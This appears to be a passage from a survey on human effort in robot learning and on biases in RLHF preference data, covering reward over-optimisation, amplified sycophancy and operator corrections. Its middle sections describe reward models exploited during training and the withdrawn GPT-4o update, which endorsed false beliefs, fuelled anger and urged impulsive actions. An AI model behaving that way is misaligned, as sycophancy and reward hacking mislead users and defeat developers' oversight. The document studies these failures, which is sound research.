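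Mo and colleagues acknowledge that learning still gets harder when tasks are longer or when camera images do not clearly show whether an attempt succeeded. Their experiments cannot separate these causes. Moving the sandbag took about seven seconds, so the task's length alone hardly explains the low success rates. The bag also changes shape in the gripper, and the ball's path depends on friction.

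### Practising only the weak parts

One remedy is to reward each difficult part of a task separately. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, a system that leaves a pretrained vision-language-action model unchanged and trains small corrections for the parts where it tends to fail. For example, when a robot moves a cable from one router to another, the pretrained model already unplugs the cable reliably, so the robot practises only the insertion. Each attempt at a part lasts 3 to 15 seconds and earns its own reward.

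After 29 minutes of practice, success on the cable task rose from 50% to 95%. In another task, the robot had to sort ten small LEGO bricks within a time limit. It often failed to close its gripper far enough because its training data came from larger bricks. After 17 minutes of practice at grasping, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. The hardest task was to open a case, insert two earbuds and close it. Success quadrupled but reached only about 40%. Each figure comes from 20 test attempts.

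The researchers gave rival methods the same amount of robot time on the same tasks. None came close to PARTS, and one did worse than the original model. But some of the rival methods normally use human corrections during practice, which the researchers did not allow. The comparison therefore shows that concentrating practice on weak parts helps, but not that it works better than corrections from a good operator.

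PARTS moves much of the human work from practice to preparation. People watch the pretrained model fail and identify the parts of the task it does badly. For each part, they record a few demonstrations and specify where it begins, which movements the policy may correct and by how much, and what counts as success. AI coding agents turn these specifications into programs that switch the corrections on and off, check whether each attempt succeeded, and reset the scene when the robot can do so. People then review the programs' decisions.

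People also still do some of the work during practice. A properly inserted earbud looks much like one lying loosely on the case, so a person has to check the automatic success labels. A person also has to remove inserted earbuds because the robot cannot.

With this approach, human effort depends more on how many weak parts a task has than on how long it lasts. Ten LEGO bricks needed no more preparation than one, because the robot used the same grasping corrections for each. A household task with ten different weak parts would need ten specifications.

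### What each new task costs

A new task brings a set of costs that do not depend on how many robots will do it.

| What people provide | Examples |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20 to 30 per task for HIL-SERL, 50 for ARMADA, 94 to 150 for Zhai and colleagues |
| A success check | About 1,200 labelled examples for HIL-SERL; a written criterion and a reviewed program for Su and colleagues |
| Resets | A scripted movement where possible, otherwise a person beside the robot |
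| Safety limits | Bounds on how far the policy may depart from the pretrained model's movements in PARTS |
| Operator practice | Learning where the policy fails and how to correct it consistently |

If preparing task $k$ takes $F_k$ hours of human work, and corrections and resets during training take another $c_k$ hours, then $K$ tasks take

$$H=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(F_k+c_k)$$

Suppose preparation takes 20 hours per task and corrections and resets take 5. A hundred tasks then require 2,500 hours, or 2,000 if the robots need no help during training. Automatic corrections like AutoSERL's mainly reduce $c_k$, so they have a limited effect on the total unless preparation time also falls.

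Some of the human effort falls with experience. An operator who has learned to insert a plug will probably learn to insert a USB stick faster, and one reset routine may work for both. AI coding agents already write some of the checks and resets. Safety limits are harder to reuse, because a force harmless to a cardboard box may break a test tube. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly model safety, so for now the limits have to come from outside the method.

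### Whether corrections on one task help with another

The human effort needed for each new task would fall much faster if corrections on earlier tasks also helped the policy learn later ones. Few experiments test this directly.

*SOP* used Recap to train one policy on several tasks and compared it with policies trained on one task each. The shared policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at restocking an open cooler, and the single-task policy in 86%. Both succeeded in 75% of attempts at restocking a freezer. With 50 attempts per policy, the difference on the cooler could easily be chance. Sharing one policy did no clear harm, but experience from other tasks gave no visible benefit either, even though these two tasks are very similar.

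The eight-task policy of Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It scored higher on every task than the policy trained only on demonstrations, so the tasks can at least improve together. But because the robots kept practising all eight, the experiment does not show whether corrections on tea would have reduced the number needed for fruit juice.

The evidence that broad pretraining helps is better. *SOP* pretrained models on an eighth, a half or all of about 160 hours of robot data, then gave each the same kind of practice. Models with more pretraining performed better both before and after practice. Physical Intelligence's general model likewise learned from recordings made by specialists on several tasks. Human work on old tasks can therefore make new ones easier if it goes into a large shared dataset, but these results don't separate the value of corrections from that of the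 other recordings.

Training on new tasks can also damage old skills. In simulation, *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) starts with a model that succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on ten old tasks after a change of camera view. Training it on demonstrations of two new tasks raised success on those tasks to 95% but lowered the average on the old ones to 21.4%. Success with a hammer fell from 80% to 2%, while success at placing a cup rose from 24% to 46%. With the paper's remedy, the average on the old tasks fell only to 36.0%. The model learned from demonstrations rather than live corrections, but a policy that copies corrections could lose old skills in the same way.

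Zhai and colleagues report that training only on newly collected data often had this effect in their robot fleet. They describe two ways to prevent it. One is to retrain the policy on all past data together with the new, which takes more computing but little extra human work. The other is to reduce the influence of examples that the policy finds surprising. If $L$ is the policy's error on an example, the method multiplies that example's effect on training by

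$$e^{-L/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how cautious the training is. With $\tau=1$, an example with an error of 0.2 keeps 82% of its effect and one with an error of 3 keeps only 5%. This protects old skills from sudden changes, but corrections to unfamiliar failures also produce large errors, so the policy at first learns little from some of the most informative human input. Their influence grows as the policy becomes more familiar with them.

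An experiment in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) shows how researchers could measure transfer more directly. Participants watch a robot try to place a cup upright on a table. When it fails, they correct it in words, for example by telling it to grasp the cup from the top. The system stores what it learns as a written skill. The robot then tries to place a box upright on a shelf, either with or without the stored skills, so the researchers can compare the number of failures and the effort people spend on corrections. Reinforcement learning on robots needs the same kind of test, with pairs of tasks that differ more than these two.

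### Expert raters for language models

Human effort scales similarly for language models. Once raters have helped train a model, any number of people can use it without further ratings, just as any number of robots can share a policy. Raters also have an advantage over robot operators because an answer can wait until the next day without tying up a machine, and they don't have to reset anything after reading it.

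A new subject, however, requires raters who understand it. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and difficult work costs far more. Wen and colleagues gave raters up to ten minutes to check a program, and the raters still accepted many faulty ones. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 programs would take about 1,700 hours and cost $170,000 at $100 an hour. Automatic tests can replace some of this work in programming, but a developer who wants reliable judgements of medical or legal advice has to find and pay different experts for each field.

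## When errors in human preferences cancel and when training amplifies them

Collecting more ratings improves a reward model only if the raters' mistakes don't consistently favor the same kind of answer. Suppose careful raters prefer a correct answer to a flattering one 55% of the time. If one rating in five comes from someone who picks at random, the correct answer still wins 54% of comparisons. If that person always picks the flattering answer instead, the correct answer wins only 44%, and the reward model learns to score flattery higher.

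Raters who pick at random introduce *random error*, and raters who always lean towards flattery introduce *systematic error*. More data reduces only the random error. With $n$ independent comparisons and a true win rate of $p$, the measured win rate typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and half a point for 10,000. With 10,000 comparisons, a developer can therefore be nearly certain that the correct answer wins despite the random raters, but can be just as certain of the wrong result if the raters are biased.

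In this example, random errors still shrink the correct answer's lead in the Bradley-Terry formula from 0.20 to 0.16. They may also distort the ranking if they are more common for some answers than for others, for instance because raters skim long ones. Disagreement between people who want different things, covered in an earlier section, is a separate problem because nobody has made a mistake.

### Too much optimisation

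Even random errors in a reward model's scores become harmful when training searches for the highest score, because some scores are high by accident. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from a simple case. Each answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. An answer with score $s$ then has an average true value of

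$$s\cdot\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

where $V_{\text{true}}$ and $V_{\text{error}}$ are the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors have a third of the variance of the true values, an answer with a score of 4 is worth 3 on average, and one with a score of 8 is worth 6. The developer gets less than the scores promise, but a higher score still means a better answer.

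Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised a language model against them. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called *reward over-optimisation*.

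One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The true gain followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and has vanished at $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

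The simulated raters in this experiment always chose the answer with the higher true score, so over-optimisation doesn't require human error. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons has its own errors, and the policy learns to exploit them during training. More comparisons reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

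Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

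Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the divergence allowed from the starting policy, $\sigma$ measures how much answers vary in true value, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

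Extra data adds little to the gain. If the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 10,000 to a million raises it by about 22%. Aouad and colleagues checked this rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, and the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

The same rule holds if the labels contain random Bradley-Terry noise. The noise lowers the guaranteed gain, but that gain still grows with data in the same way. However, the gain is in whatever the labels measure. If raters consistently prefer flattery, then under this rule a developer with more comparisons can safely apply more pressure towards flattery.

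### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it endorses a user's false belief. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that it probably does. Before RLHF, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that raters who compare the two answers prefer the one that agrees 60% of the time.

From this preference, the reward model learns to score agreeing answers $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ higher than correcting ones. As in the wrong-drawer example, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{\kappa r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\kappa=1/\beta$, so a lighter penalty means a larger $\kappa$ and more optimisation pressure. If all agreeing answers have the same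 score and all correcting answers share a lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41\kappa}\approx 1.5^{\kappa}$.

| Optimisation pressure $\kappa$ | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |

At $\kappa=5$, the model agrees with the false belief more often than the raters preferred agreement. The raters were almost evenly split, but the training objective rewards any answer that scores higher, so a small lead in the score can produce a large change in behaviour.

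Best-of-$n$ sampling magnifies the preference even more readily, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. In this example it picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $n$ answers agrees, which has probability $1-0.7^n$, or 76% with four answers. The result would be the same if raters favoured agreement only 51 to 49, provided the reward model had learned that preference.

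### When training makes sycophancy worse

Real answers vary in quality, so some corrections score higher than some agreeing answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in general. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the best policy at pressure $\kappa$, the change in the share of agreeing answers is exactly

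$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\;e^{\kappa r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]}$$

The covariance measures whether agreement and high scores tend to occur together in the model's answers before RLHF. Training increases sycophancy if they do and reduces it if they tend to occur apart.

Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\kappa r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero if the model almost always corrected the user before training. In the example above, a model that agreed in only 0.1% of answers would still agree in less than 1% at $\kappa=5$. It is therefore much harder to train a model to agree with a user's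 mistake about a fact if the model already states that fact reliably.

With little optimisation pressure, the direction of the change depends on the *mean reward gap*, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. For each pair, they convert the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer to $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. Their bias statistic is the average of these values over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and data are unlimited, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. If the formula is only roughly right, a large enough positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap.

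Agreement can win most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are $0.9\times0.41+0.1\times(-4.60)\approx-0.09$, so light training would reduce sycophancy. A developer who only counted how often raters preferred agreement would wrongly predict an increase.

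Strong pressure can also reverse the direction in which training changes sycophancy, because a few very high scores come to dominate the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% are excellent and score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, and at $\kappa=0.5$ training makes it more common. At $\kappa=2$, training favours the excellent corrections enough that sycophancy falls. Rare agreeing answers with very high scores would have the opposite effect. The mean reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is light.

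### Testing 64 agreeing answers against 64 corrections

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Some prompts were factual questions with a hint that the user held a false belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it.

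The reward models gave answers that agreed with the user's mistake a higher average score than truthful answers on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Truthful answers scored higher on most prompts, so these raters' preferences didn't produce a general bias towards flattery. But an average over all prompts would hide the large minority on which training encourages agreement with the user's mistake.

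The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They grouped the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a different language model that had not been instructed to agree or correct. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

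This is good evidence for the second half of the mechanism, from scores to behaviour, but weaker evidence for the first half, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the bias of the raters behind these reward models. The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. An answer written to support the user probably sounds warmer and more confident, and a reward model may score that tone highly whether or not the answer agrees with the user. The study did not control for tone or length. The reward models were also fairly small, and companies often use larger ones trained on data they don't publish.

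To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.41, which equals the lead that the raters gave to agreement, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. The researchers prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the policy trained with this penalty differs least from the one that ordinary RLHF produces. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the raters taught the model about other qualities.

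They did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling. The penalty also needs a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief. People often endorse beliefs indirectly, such as by leaving out an objection, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the program misses. The penalty also does not remove the sycophancy present before RLHF, when 30% of the model's answers were sycophantic.

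### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

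OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

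User ratings can be a useful signal and still lead training to reward agreement with false beliefs if they carry too much weight. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.2 lower than a correction, while users' ratings score it 0.4 higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, corrections still lead by 0.05. If they make up half, agreement leads by 0.1. This moderate change in the weights makes training favour agreement over correction, and optimisation then amplifies that tendency.

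OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update.

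The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked an answer when they read it. Casper and colleagues had warned that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both depend on human approval. A larger trial would have measured the users' approval more precisely and probably supported the release more strongly. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it was evidence from a source other than the users' approval.

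The case also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the prompt's false belief. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts when they use its feedback buttons. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much the buttons contributed.

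OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help more with advice people come to regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

### Whether stress biases raters

A bias towards agreement depends on what an answer contains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that raters' working conditions could also bias their choices. It suggests that raters who work under stress for long periods, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters work for the same contractor under the same conditions, their preferences may shift together.

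Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. This gives it a lead of 0.12 in the reward model. Training then multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at $\kappa=5$ and 3.3 at $\kappa=10$.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of size $g$ and the correlation between the errors of two people in the same group is $\rho$, then $N$ raters provide only as much information as

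$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 48. With one rating each, 1,000 independent raters would measure a preference to within about 1.6 points, so a shift of 3 points might just stand out. With 48, the uncertainty is about 7 points and the shift disappears in it. The correlation does not make the average shift any larger. Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't help either, because raters with the same bias agree.

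Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts, and little of it directly concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Companies may also have deliberately trained their models to sound warm, which would look similar to an outside observer.

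The hypothesis makes predictions that could be wrong. Raters should prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material. Models affected by the bias should be unusually comforting when users write about trauma or loneliness, but not when they ask for neutral information. Outsiders can test the second prediction on publicly available models. Testing the first requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies and their contractors have. Stable preferences over a working day, after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the rating rules, would count against the hypothesis.

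### Correcting for a known bias

If developers knew exactly how people err, they could account for those errors when inferring what people want. Most methods instead assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. The Bradley-Terry formula is one version of this assumption. Several researchers have studied what happens when this or another assumption about people is wrong, mainly for demonstrations, where a robot tries to infer a person's goal from their actions.

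A bias can even help a robot learn someone's preferences if the robot knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who wanted to merge into traffic and differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preference, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, and the rest merged. A robot that knew how short-sighted they were could narrow four possible preferences down to about two. In a set of small random decision problems, nearly every bias the researchers tried was, at some strength, more informative about preferences than perfect rationality.

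When the robot instead treated a biased person as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person values the small reward almost as much as the large one. More demonstrations of the same kind would strengthen this mistake. The robot often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. All of these people were simulated, each with a single programmed bias.

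A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a larger, cheaper one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Some of a robot's errors about which options a person had cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors neither help nor hurt on average if the robot is as likely to imagine options the person never had as to miss options the person did have, and the person would have made the same choice in either case. The worst results in their simulations came when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot believed they had rejected it. In the extreme case, the robot infers the opposite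 of what the person wants.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. Their first result is that, in any task with continuous actions and for any set of demonstrations, a robot can get a person's goal badly wrong even if the person's behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. The squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half of the largest possible value.

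The proof constructs a highly contrived example. Suppose the robot has seen a person take a single action, 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its model associates high actions with high values of some goal parameter. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when the parameter is almost zero, they are a billion times more likely than predicted to act within a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, the person hardly ever acts inside it, so the model is almost perfect overall. But the observed action is inside the window, so it is strong evidence that the parameter is near zero, while the robot infers that the parameter is high.

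Real people are unlikely to have a bias at exactly the points where a robot happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla and then switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

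where $\theta^*$ describes the person's true goal, $\hat\theta$ is the robot's estimate, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The right side is the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, multiplied by a constant. If a better model halves this difference, the largest possible squared error also halves.

The guarantee can be too loose to be useful in practice. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues limit the difference in behaviour to

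$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma^*$ is the person's discount factor and $\tilde\gamma$ is the one the model assumes. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the limit is 900, which allows for almost any behaviour. Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation tasks in which the smoothness condition fails.

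Their experimental results were more encouraging than these limits. In simulated navigation and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred goal. The researchers also collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the robot's model treated them as near-perfect pilots, the robot inferred the wrong landing target. As the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the model, the robot's estimate of the target steadily improved.

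The researchers could build the better model because they knew where the landing pad was and could tell a badly flown approach from a deliberate landing somewhere else. Developers who train a chatbot on comparisons often have no such reference. They can check a rater's choice against the facts when an answer is about muscle and fat, but when an answer offers comfort or personal advice, they may be unable to tell a biased choice from a sincere preference.

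## What operators do when they take over a learning robot

A robot operator's corrections are easier to check than a rater's opinion of a comforting answer. In a simulator, researchers can train a policy that performs the task very well, then use its critic to score every movement a person makes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight people. On average their corrections helped, but they were much worse than many training methods assume.

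### Eight people at the controls

The participants already knew how to steer a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and a person controlled the arm in about 40,000 of them.

Operators tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Progress is measured as $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$, the change over the last $k$ steps in $V$, the reference estimate of how promising a state is. The reference critic's scores for the robot's actions were nearly identical just before a takeover and at other times. They should have been lower before takeovers if people step in when the robot makes a bad move, as many methods assume.

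This describes the average takeover better than any particular one. A rule that flagged stalled progress over nine steps caught 61% of the interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A rule that flagged single bad actions did worse: it caught 45% of the interventions, and only 11% of the moments it flagged were real ones.

To measure the quality of corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues used the ratio

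$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, so corrections were worse than what people do when they perform the whole task themselves. One small movement can rarely triple the time a task takes, so the critic was probably also too harsh on movements that its own policy never makes.

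Takeovers also looked poor when judged as a whole. In 83.0% of them, the arm advanced more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended further from success than it began.

The robot's actions were often bad as well. Depending on the participant, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. A method that always assumes the person was right would therefore be wrong in roughly three to five corrections out of ten, compared with five out of ten for choosing between the two actions at random.

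People also often used a different strategy from the one the policy eventually learned. For example, a person may grasp an object from the left while the policy learns to grasp it from the right. Both the participants and the final policies succeeded in about 70 to 80% of attempts, but the reference critic scored the policies' actions higher. Some of the human actions it counted as errors may therefore have been workable alternatives.

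### How a poor correction reaches the policy

The most direct way to learn from a takeover is to imitate the operator, as HG-DAgger does. It copies whatever the operator does, including mistakes, which matters most for robots that are hard to steer, such as the humanoids in *ROVE*. To take over, the operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and matches the robot's pose with their own body. Even skilled operators then often pull back a hand, keep fumbling or need time to adjust. On two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, HG-DAgger produced a hesitant policy that succeeded less often than one trained on demonstrations alone.

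The damage from poor corrections can also build up over time. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to hang a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. With HG-DAgger, the arm learned quickly at first, but its success rate later fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered the training data.

A second route is oversampling, since half of the examples in each HIL-SERL update come from the store of human steps. Zhao and colleagues consider this a key reason for the method's success, because successful steps are scarce early in training and human data contains many of them. But oversampling also increases the share of faulty human steps in each update. Suppose the human store holds 1,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 correction steps, the practice store holds 20,000 steps including the same corrections, and 30% of the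 corrections are faulty. Faulty corrections then make up 1.5% of the practice store but about 8% of the examples in each update.

A critic can still learn that a faulty correction does not lead to success, so oversampling faulty corrections does less harm than imitating them. But oversampling leaves fewer updates for the robot's own experience. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) describe a severe form of this, which they call buffer poisoning, in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*. One of their methods lets an expert control the system for the first part of training and then hands over to the policy. When the expert was badly tuned, the method collapsed. These experts were automatic controllers, so the experiment does not show how much harm people's mistakes would do.

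The third route is assigning credit or blame to the wrong steps. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and an operator needs one second to react, the robot takes ten faulty steps before the takeover, and the data doesn't mark them as faulty. If the operator then rescues the attempt, those steps get credit for the success. With a discount factor of 0.97 and success 30 steps after the takeover, the first faulty step receives a value of about 0.30, even if the robot would have failed on its own.

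In principle, HIL-SERL's critic avoids this because its updates use the action the policy would take next, rather than the one the operator took. But at a takeover, the only recorded action is often the operator's. The critic must then estimate the value of the policy's own action from similar cases, and the operator's success can inflate that estimate.

A robot can also be penalised for the wrong steps. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed learning from the takeover itself as well as from the operator's movements. A takeover indicates that the robot was in a bad state, and the absence of one indicates that its behaviour was good enough. Every step therefore provides information, but the method relies on operators reacting promptly. If the robot takes 10 steps per second and the operator reacts one second late, penalising only the last step before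 the takeover leaves the other nine faulty steps without a direct penalty. Penalising the last three seconds instead also penalises 20 steps that may have been fine.

### Trusting operators where they are consistent

Zhao and colleagues designed a method, SiLRI, that limits the first route. They noticed that operators moved in much the same way each time they picked up the knot, but varied where the task demanded precision. SiLRI therefore uses the variation in people's movements to decide how closely to follow them in each state:

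$$\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's movement in state $s$, $\beta(s)$ is the average movement that a model of the operator predicts, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread around that average, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The policy has to stay close to the operators where they are consistent, but it can follow its critic more freely where they vary.

To apply this limit, training minimises

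$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term favours movements that the critic $Q$ rates highly, and the second favours copying the operator. A separate network learns the weight $\lambda(s)$, which rises where the policy exceeds the limit and falls where it does not. In a cabinet-opening task, the average weight quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3. Imitation's share of the total weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, fell from more than half to less than a quarter.

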